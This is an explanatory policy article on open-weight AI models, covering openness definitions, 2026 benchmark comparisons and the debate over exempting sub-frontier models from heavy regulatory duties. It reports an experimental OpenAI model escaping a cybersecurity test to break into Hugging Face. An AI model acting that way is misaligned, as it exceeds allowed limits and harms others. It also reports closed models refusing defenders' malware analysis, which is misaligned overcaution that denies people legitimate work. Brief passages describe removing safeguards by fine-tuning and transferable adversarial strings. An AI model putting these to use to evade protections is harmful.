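# Open-weight AI models: their benefits for oversight, safety research and shared influence, and the case for exempting those below the frontier

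## What open-weight models are and what an exemption would cover

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the weights and run, study or change the model on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means the weights stay on servers the company controls and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface.

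Several governments now place safety duties on the developers of powerful models, but these duties are not well suited to open-weight models. Supporters of open release say that it lets outsiders check the models, makes safety research possible beyond a few companies and spreads influence over the technology. Many of them conclude that the law should exempt open models below the frontier (the highest capability available at the time) from its heavier requirements. Critics reply that nobody can take back a published model and that users can remove its protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records proposals in both directions, from stricter testing before an open release to exemptions from reporting duties, and recommends neither.

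### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training text better. The resulting file of weights can be very large. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives the download size as 2.22 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 626 gigabytes in a compressed version with a little over four bits per weight. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

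Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own hardware or on rented machines, so confidential documents need never reach the developer. They can read the weights and record the model's internal activity while it works, which researchers call white-box access. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as uses. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests. Users can merge two related models by combining their weights, and they can upload the result for others. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered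 copy, after which ordinary users need no expertise.

A customer of a closed model sends in text or images and gets an answer back. Programmers can build the model into their own software, and some developers offer fine-tuning on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, refuse them and suspend accounts, which makes misuse harder but sometimes gets in the way of legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model.

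### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. The next models on the scale are available only through one application, as the image generator Midjourney is. Programmers can call the models after that from their own software, and at the following step customers can also fine-tune them through the developer. Models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open still. The most open releases also include the training data and code, some with licence limits on use and some without.

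Journalists and companies often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights for an AI system to qualify. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, developers must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not hand over data that they have no right to share, but they must describe all the training data and list where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale.

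*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a classification the Linux Foundation has adopted, distinguishes two properties that the word "open" can refer to, completeness and openness. Completeness is how many of 17 components of the development process the developer releases. Openness is whether each component has a licence that doesn't restrict its use.

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. A user can build on such a model but cannot reproduce it or confirm everything the developer says about it.
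- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, together with the evaluation data, so that outsiders can check benchmark claims.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

A restrictive licence on a required component disqualifies the whole release from counting as open. The research collaboration BigScience released far more than the weights of its model BLOOM, yet White and colleagues class the model as merely "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses.

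An exemption's reach depends on which definition the statute uses. If it exempts only models that are "open-source" in the Open Source Initiative's sense, it will leave out most of the leading downloadable models, because their makers publish neither training code nor adequate information about training data. A definition based only on downloadable weights would include them all, even those whose training data no outsider can examine. But some of the benefits that supporters cite, especially the ability to check a developer's claims, depend on the components that a weights-only definition doesn't require.

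### What the developer gives up

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot monitor how they use it, notice a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to a user. It also cannot update their copies. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, so the flaw may remain in every product that others have built on the old one. Nor can the developer recall the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

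The developer's remaining control therefore lies almost entirely before publication, and in 2026 several companies slowed down at that stage. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company previewed the model on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, in Beijing, removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Leaving dangerous material out of training has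 an advantage over adding refusals afterwards, because a downloader cannot switch on an ability the model never acquired, though they can still try to teach it.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

The argument for an exemption depends largely on what "below the frontier" means. It can describe a model's rank relative to the current best, which is how Tse and colleagues use it. Their framework applies to open-weight models that approach or match the current best, and for releases well below that level they recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community. (Z.AI makes the GLM models, so it has a stake in how the phrase is defined.) The phrase can also refer to a fixed level of ability, or a stand-in for it such as the amount of computation used in training. Legislators have mostly drawn this kind of line.

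The two readings classify the same model differently. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and its rivals on several coding and science benchmarks. AI SWE is Amazon's own set of software tasks, which it kept out of Ergo's training data. DeepSWE is a public coding benchmark, and Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific work on a computer. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt.

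| Model | Status | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed, current | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed, current | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed, current | 78.7 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Ergo | open-weight | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed, previous generation | 55.3 | 69.2 | 6.3 |
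| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed, previous generation | 40.8 | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open-weight | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open-weight | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

On AI SWE, Ergo scores well below the current closed models but above the ones they replaced. By rank, it is below the frontier, but it would be above a fixed line that a legislator had set at GPT-5.5's level when that model was new. A definition by rank lets exempt models grow more capable every year as the leading models advance, while under a fixed level fewer and fewer new models qualify unless somebody raises it. The better choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute capabilities or from what it adds to the tools that people, including defenders, already have.

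A model's rank also depends on which test is used and who runs it. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the table on DeepSWE, but scores only a little over half as much as the current closed models on Terminal-Bench Science. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, it scored 55 in October, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other closed flagships. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time an open-weight model had come so close. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4, while Amazon's run gave 30.1%. A regulator who exempts models "below the frontier" therefore has to choose the test and decide who runs it.

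### Light duties and heavy duties

Supporters usually ask for an exemption from heavy duties. Light duties mostly require a developer to document the model and write a policy for respecting copyright before release. These are no harder for an open developer to meet than for a closed one. They are also useful, since White and colleagues found that many open models come with little information on where the training data came from or how the developer processed it.

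Heavy duties include risk assessment before release, outside audit, incident reporting, monitoring of use, licensing, and liability for what later users do. Some of these assume that the developer still controls the model. Tse and colleagues looked for measures that depend on this assumption in a general risk framework for frontier AI, and found identity checks on customers, limits on access, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and the power to roll back a release. No developer can do these things for a copy on someone else's machine. A law that required them for every copy would in effect forbid publishing weights.

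A developer can, however, carry out risk assessments and audits before releasing the weights. If anything, these are more demanding for an open model, because the tester must consider what a capable adversary could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. The operator of a closed model can test the system roughly as customers will use it, including its filters.

Open-weight developers can do only some incident reporting. They will miss most misuse, but they can pass on what they learn from public reports, altered copies on hosting sites and abuse of their own paid services. Liability is the least settled of these issues. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be liable when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

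So a single exemption from "heavy obligations" would combine two different concessions. Exempting developers from monitoring excuses them from something they cannot do, so the choice is whether to allow open release at all or to shift the task to hosting sites and the firms that deploy the model, as Tse and colleagues propose. Developers can test models before release, though doing so is burdensome, so the case for exempting them from testing depends on the claim that models below the frontier pose little risk.

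### Open models in December 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the main families as GLM from Z.AI (also called Zhipu), Kimi from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, and Qwen from Alibaba. It also cites a British government estimate that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these models on most of Amazon's tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the three-trillion-weight class, and the company released the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

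Chinese firms have a commercial reason to give weights away. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, describes an effort to win users put off by rising American prices; Zhipu's coding subscription cost a tenth of Anthropic's premium plans. Zhipu uses free weights alongside this paid service, through which it offered its newest model, GLM-5.4, in November. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

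Mistral markets its models as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It trained Large 4, which has one trillion weights, in its own European data centres and released the weights in late October under its own licence. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. It gives away its model Ergo, also under its own licence, but can still earn money by renting it out on its cloud service.

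Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of these models, publishes Nemotron and several more specialised families under OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation developed for AI models. Nvidia plausibly sells more chips when many firms can run cheap models themselves. Nemotron 3 Ultra, at the bottom of Amazon's table, solved about 4% of the AI SWE tasks.

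## The case for exempting open models

Supporters of an exemption base their case on how open weights benefit people other than the developers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists three such benefits: external oversight, faster progress, and distributed control over AI.

Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and they want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. But they judge that openness had brought substantial net benefits up to 2023. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), is much more favorable to open release but gives nearly the same list.

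### Three claimed benefits

Supporters say that open weights allow oversight without the developer's permission. A researcher who wants to test a closed model has to accept the company's terms, and the company can change or withdraw the model halfway through the work. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep testing the same version for years and publish whatever they find. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Mozilla and 22 other organisations, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Bommasani and colleagues say that outsiders can judge a model's abilities and risks better when the developer also publishes the training data.

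They also expect faster progress. Few universities or start-ups can afford to train a large model, but many can download one and adapt it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some research requires open models, including some work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), security and making models cheaper to run. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to members of the House of Representatives on 1 December 2026 and described open models as tools for evaluating AI systems and their safety. Seger and colleagues specify "beneficial" progress, since free weights can speed up harmful projects too.

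Much of the optimism about progress is based on the record of open-source software. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group in Washington, cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. CDT accepts that AI may not repeat this history. Seger and colleagues expect it won't, at least for the most capable models, partly because a flaw in a model is harder to fix than a bug in a program.

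The third benefit is that open models let more people make decisions about AI. The developer of a closed model chooses which uses to forbid, and its customers have to accept that choice. It may also sell products that compete with theirs. With an open model, customers can decide what to allow and can keep using a version that works. Companies that build on closed models told CDT that frequent changes to models and terms of service made it harder to honour contracts with their own clients.

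CDT also worries that if only a few closed models are available, many employers or lenders may rely on the same one, which may wrongly reject the same person at all of them. It also worries that a few companies would decide what knowledge and opinions people can get from AI, much as social media companies already decide what people may post. Openness doesn't always weaken large companies, though. CDT acknowledges that Google gained power from its open-source phone operating system and browser, even as they challenged Apple and Microsoft.

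### The argument for an exemption

These benefits don't establish that open models should be exempt from anything. A government could accept all of them and still require an audit before each release. The argument for an exemption needs four further premises, which supporters usually make separately:

1. Most of the benefit of an open release goes to people other than the developer, so developers will not bear heavy costs to provide it.
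2. After release, a developer cannot monitor, shut down or recall the copies.
3. Much of the cost of complying with the law is fixed, so it falls hardest on universities, non-profits and small firms.
4. An open model below the frontier adds little to what people could already do with other models and tools.

If all four are true, heavy duties on these models probably cost society more than they save.

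The case against heavy duties depends a lot on how many releases they would stop. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model is worth $300,000 to a university laboratory, in grants and reputation, and $5 million to the people who would study it or build on it. The law then requires a risk assessment and an outside audit, which together cost $500,000. This is more than the laboratory would gain by publishing, so it keeps the model to itself, and society loses $5.3 million of benefits. Preventing the release was worthwhile only if the model would have done more than $5.3 million of harm. If the laboratory had been rich enough to pay and publish anyway, the requirements would have needed to prevent only $500,000 of harm to justify their cost.

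How far the benefits go to others differs between developers. The premise fits a university or a non-profit well, and it also fits a company that mainly sells access to its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that customers may use an open model instead of paying for a closed one, which leaves developers with less revenue to invest. The premise is weaker for Nvidia and Amazon, which can recover much of the value through their other sales.

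Even where the premise holds, a government could reward developers for publishing their models instead of exempting them from duties. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published in October 2026, proposes this. The leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each only after passing an independent risk evaluation. This would produce more open models while keeping the evaluation, which is one of the heaviest duties.

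The premise that open developers have little control over how their models are used needs the least evidence, because it mostly follows from what publishing weights means. Bommasani and colleagues show how a law can go wrong by overlooking it. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a plan that suggested making developers liable for harm, which would make open developers answer for versions that strangers had altered. Closed developers, by contrast, have enough control over use that some already promise to protect their customers from copyright claims.

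Rules on marking AI-generated content raise a similar problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in its output so that software can recognise it later. The methods available for language models in 2023 stopped working when somebody fine-tuned the model, so an open developer could not guarantee that the watermark would survive. A rule that applies equally to all developers can therefore be impossible for open developers to follow. None of this is an argument against testing models before release.

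The premise about fixed costs is weaker now than when Bommasani and colleagues made it. They argued that open developers tended to have less money than the largest AI companies, most of which kept their models closed. That was true of non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. But Meta was already publishing its models then, and by December 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba were doing so too. An audit that would ruin a small laboratory is a minor expense for any of these companies. The premise is therefore a better argument for relief for small developers, open or closed, than for all open developers. Bommasani and colleagues also give no estimate of what compliance would cost.

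Bommasani and colleagues do not want to remove every duty on developers. They suggest that the law might require developers to disclose their training data in some cases, because those who publish it are easier for copyright holders to sue than those who use the same data and keep quiet. Stability AI, which makes image generators, faced lawsuits after using a public dataset.

The claim that models below the frontier add little risk is the most contested of the four premises. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues found little rigorous evidence that open language models posed risks beyond those of closed models or search engines. They made an exception for open image generators, which people had used to make sexual images of children and of real adults who had not consented. These generators take far less compute to train than a large language model. An exemption for every model below a set amount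 of training compute would therefore have covered the models with the best-documented harms.

They proposed measures by companies other than the model's developer. Websites that host image generators can remove the worst ones. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are, social networks can limit the spread of disinformation, and browsers can block the malicious software that fraudulent emails carry. If these measures work, extra duties on the developer prevent less harm, and the case for an exemption is stronger. The measures also help against misuse of closed models, which duties on open developers don't address.

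Facts about each premise are not enough to weigh the burden of the duties against the harm they prevent. CSET points out that many effects of open models are hard to measure, and that people facing this uncertainty tend to base their judgments on whichever benefits or risks they already care about. Someone who worries most about the power of a few companies will accept a vaguer danger of misuse than someone who worries most about biological weapons.

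### Who makes the argument

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement on AI safety and openness in October 2023. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. In March 2024 Mozilla, CDT and other groups wrote to the US Commerce Department to defend openness in AI. Mozilla has a commercial interest in open models, since its company Mozilla.ai builds products with them.

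CDT objects to broad rules against creating or publishing open models when the risks are speculative. It asks the government to help researchers and companies work out good practice first. It also argues that the First Amendment protects the freedom to publish, so the government may have to narrowly tailor any restriction on open models. This argument applies however capable the model is, although a serious enough danger could justify a restriction. CDT is a non-profit, but it has long taken part of its funding from technology companies.

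Bommasani and colleagues ask for less than a full exemption. They want legislators to consult open developers, to demand evidence of marginal risk, and to be wary of licensing requirements and of holding developers liable for what later users do. *Science* published a version of their argument in 2024. Most of the group are academics, but one of them, Percy Liang, also co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for running open models.

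The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses, wants the law to be neutral between open and closed models. In BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, urges governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". BSA's members build products with both kinds of model and want to keep choosing between them, partly to hold down their costs. The alliance repeated its appeal to lawmakers in December 2026 (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Congress was considering new bills that week, including one that would require approval before any advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

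Neutrality and exemption can lead to different laws. A duty on every developer to monitor use would be formally neutral, but open developers could not meet it. An exemption would spare them and keep the duty on closed developers. BSA's principle would put the duty on whoever deploys the model. It would also relieve closed developers of duties that apply only because they released a model, which an exemption for open models need not do.

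### Exempting every open model

Some supporters would exempt every open model, even the most capable in the world, and have the law regulate what people do with AI instead.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, Google's AI research group, has given the clearest reasons. In his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024, he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Whether the motor is safe depends on the finished product. If the law held manufacturers liable for every misuse, he argued, they would stop making useful motors. CSET also quotes Ng warning that licences for large models would slow innovation, and accusing some large companies of lobbying for such licences to avoid competing with open source. Ng runs AI Fund, which creates and invests in start-ups and benefits from cheap models with few legal conditions.

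In a statement that CSET quotes, Yann LeCun argued that closed systems would soon control most of the information people see, and that this was a greater danger than any imaginable catastrophe from the misuse of open models. His view suited Meta, where he was then chief AI scientist, because the company was publishing its Llama models for others to build on.

Huang has defended open models at the frontier as well as below it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials in Washington debated how to respond. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang wanted Americans to embrace such models. Two days later, Tom's Hardware reported, he wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nvidia then warned that blanket restrictions on open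 frontier systems would weaken defences and concentrate power. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that Nvidia may profit from a shift to open models.

By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the joint letter that Huang shared, including Amazon and, later, OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reported on 27 July that Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed, and noted that a company's source of income can help predict its position. Several of the first signatories publish weights, and others rent out computers or invest in start-ups. OpenAI is a less obvious supporter because it earns most of its money from closed models, though it has published some open ones. These commercial interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong,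 but they are a reason to look for evidence from people without a financial stake.

Supporters of the moderate and stronger versions agree about the benefits, the loss of control after release and the burden on small developers, but they disagree about what to do when a model is dangerous. The moderate argument applies only while an open model adds little risk, so it no longer holds once a model gives people a harmful ability they could not get elsewhere. With a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro, a supporter of the moderate version could ask Moonshot AI to test it thoroughly before publishing the weights, while a supporter of the stronger version would leave that decision to the company.

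The claim that models below the frontier are harmless is not enough to justify exempting a dangerous one. LeCun answered that the power of closed developers is worse than the danger from open models, but nobody has measured either. Supporters have since become less dismissive of misuse, and the July letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

The letter responds that openness helps defenders. If attackers use advanced AI, people defending a computer network need models of similar ability that they can adapt and run themselves. Supporters cite the Hugging Face attack, in which restrictions on closed models hampered the defenders, as The News reported. This argument gets stronger as models improve, so unlike the claim of low risk, it can apply to frontier models. But it works best for software, where defenders can often fix a flaw quickly once they find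 it. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because knowing how a disease spreads does not provide a vaccine.

Neither Huang nor the letter's signatories argue for exempting developers of frontier models from all testing. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and the signatories want protections against "real and demonstrated harms". But waiting for a demonstrated harm is risky with open weights, because by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

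Ng answers, as BSA does to some extent, that the law can deal with the danger when somebody uses the model. This works well when the user is a bank or a hospital, which regulators can inspect and fine, but badly when the user is a criminal running an altered copy in private, especially if the damage is too great for any punishment to make up for. The law would then have to rely on businesses that the criminal needs, such as companies that make DNA to order. A hacker needs no such supplier, except perhaps a firm that rents out computers powerful enough to run the model.

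## The case for judging open models by what they can do

Opponents of an exemption think a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do, whether or not anyone can download it. Under such a law, an open model that cannot help people do serious harm would need no exemption, because developers of closed models with the same ability would have no duties either. If an open model can help with serious harm, its developer should have to test it at least as thoroughly as a closed one.

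Seger and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2023. They concluded that the risks of open release might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, but that developers could publish the weights later if society became better at coping with misuse. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be too dangerous to publish, but did not say this of any existing model.

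Seger and colleagues chose "highly capable" over "frontier" because a dangerous model keeps its abilities after it falls behind the frontier. Exempting it then is safe only if defences have improved at least as fast as the leading models. Some dangerous models were never near the frontier. The paper cites research showing that ordinary AI tools from the drug industry can help design chemical weapons.

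### Why the same ability may be riskier in an open model

A developer cannot recall published weights, so a mistake lasts longer. Testers miss things, and users sometimes discover new abilities many months after a model's release. Suppose there is a 2% chance that testers have missed an ability that would cause $100 million of harm a month. The operator of a closed model notices after two months and blocks it, so the expected harm is $4 million (2% of $200 million). If the weights are public and the harm continues for three years, the expected harm is $72 million. Extra testing that halves the chance of a miss is therefore worth $2 million for the closed model and $36 million for the open one.

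On these assumptions, an exemption from testing would apply where testing is most valuable. The gap narrows if defenders soon fix the weaknesses the model exploits, and disappears if people could already get the same ability from another open model.

Safeguards that the developer runs also disappear when a model's weights are released. Seger and colleagues report that users could remove the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Users can also fine-tune an open model on harmful material, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples first. People who misuse an open model also avoid most of the expense of building one. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Someone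 looking for one critical flaw in a power grid's software may need only a few answers.

For this reason, some people want stricter limits on open models than on equally capable closed ones. A regulator could set such limits without mentioning openness, by assessing how much risk remains after counting only the safeguards that will survive release. A closed model that contains detailed information about dangerous viruses might pass this test because its operator screens requests, while an open model with the same information might fail.

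How much stricter the limits should be depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, and they are far from perfect. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Seger and colleagues use this as evidence against open release, since the open weights helped the researchers get past the closed models' safeguards. But the result also means those safeguards may reduce risk less than a regulator assumes.

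### Publishing weights to escape duties

An exemption also gives companies a reason to publish model weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn the European Union against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while similarly capable open ones face very little. They note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same year, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with minimal constraints, although it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows how differently two companies can treat models of similar general ability when no common standard exists. It doesn't establish that R1 was dangerous because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge,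 general benchmarks don't measure the risk that worried Anthropic.

A company would rarely publish its model's weights just to avoid the cost of an audit. A firm that earns $200 million from exclusive access to its model will not give that up to save $500,000. It has a much stronger reason to publish when a failed test can block a release. If all open models were exempt, a company whose closed model had failed could publish the weights instead, and still make money by hosting the model or selling the chips that run it. The developers of the most dangerous models would then benefit most from the exemption. Exempting only models below a fixed level of ability would mostly avoid this problem, provided that the level was low enough.

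### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger and colleagues proposed less risky ways to pursue each of the three benefits of openness (oversight, progress and shared control) if a model is too dangerous to publish. They accept that these alternatives would not replace everything that open release provides, so society would still lose something by keeping such a model closed.

For oversight, a developer can pay outside experts to attack or audit the model before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 in this way for dangerous abilities. For much of this work, testers only need to send prompts. Those who need to fine-tune the model could use a research interface with wider permissions, or download a copy that the developer gives only to named people. Such testing happens before the public can misuse the model, but it leaves out anyone the developer didn't think to invite.

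In a staged release, a developer offers larger and larger versions of a model through an interface and watches how people use each one. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would probably be unsafe, because users could remove the safeguards. But staged release delays the benefits, and a company that does it alone may lose customers to faster rivals. The developer also sees only what people try through the interface, where they cannot change the model as freely as they could on their own machines.

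Developers can also offer rewards to anyone who reports a safety flaw. People can then take part without an invitation, though they still don't have the weights. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for a total of $20,000 in prizes, but its own testers already knew about most of the problems.

Companies can make progress with a closed model by building products on it through plugins, which connect it to other services. The developer or an outside auditor can review the plugins first. Firms that need to test the model more deeply could download it after the developer checks their identity, funding and plans. These arrangements would serve many commercial uses, but customers would need the developer's approval and would have no right to keep a version that works.

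Safety researchers could also get special access, perhaps with large prizes for breakthroughs. Academics would do honest work, but the developer would decide which questions they can study by deciding what they may see. Seger and colleagues call this "independence by permissions". Researchers may not even know what access to request. An independent body that allocated access would help, but someone would have to give it the power to overrule the company.

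Most proposals for shared control do not involve access to models. A company could put hard decisions to a citizens' assembly selected by lot, or to a board that the public helps choose. Governments could require developers to get permission before releasing large models. These methods give a say to people who will never download a model, and Seger and colleagues think open release does little for such people. But the methods do not let anyone act on their disagreement. For example, a hospital that objects to an assembly's decision cannot take the model and run it under its own rules.

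### A tiered system

Özcan and colleagues combine several of these methods into a scale, with wider access for models that developers can show to be safe. Developers could still release most models openly. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where users don't receive the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

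Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests. One method, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, allowing open release only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. This standard is hard to meet, because nobody can test every way strangers might modify a model. Özcan and colleagues also don't want restrictions to depend on licences, since Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

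With controlled downloads, it is hard to keep the weights from spreading. Meta at first gave the weights of its original LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later somebody leaked them, and they have been on the internet ever since. A fingerprint in each copy might identify who leaked it, but would not get the weights back. Sandboxes avoid this problem but give researchers less freedom.

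### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known critic of the industry's July 2026 letter supporting open weights. He replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*, denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese models, partly because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses that such a rule would cover.

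Amodei thinks open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones, for the reasons Seger and colleagues gave. But he wants testing to determine whether a particular model is riskier, and whether its developer can reduce the risk. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment means whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend). He welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop companies from copying the abilities of rivals' models by training on their outputs at industrial scale.

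He agrees with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He mainly disagrees with the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which he thinks is at least as likely to be false as true. In August he said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks, according to Fortune (2026).

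Judging open models by what they can do is closer to the moderate case for an exemption than it appears in public debate. Supporters of both positions would exempt weak open models. They disagree about whether closed models of the same ability should also be exempt, and about how to treat strong open models.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed proposal in June. It would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A regulator would hold all covered models of equal ability to the same standards. The revenue and spending thresholds depart somewhat from judging models by what they can do, because a smaller company could train an equally dangerous model without being covered. Anthropic says a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

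The same standards would also affect open models differently. The regulator could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account", which favours a developer that can keep its safeguards running. In extreme cases, the regulator could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. In June, Amodei compared this kind of regulation to aviation safety in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Only blocking would work for an open model, so the regulator would have to rely on tests done before release.

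Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that the company was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, and that it was the only frontier laboratory not to sign the July letter, although Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models. Anthropic would benefit from tests that delayed free competitors and from limits on chips and copying. But a ban on Chinese open models would help it more directly, and Amodei opposes one.

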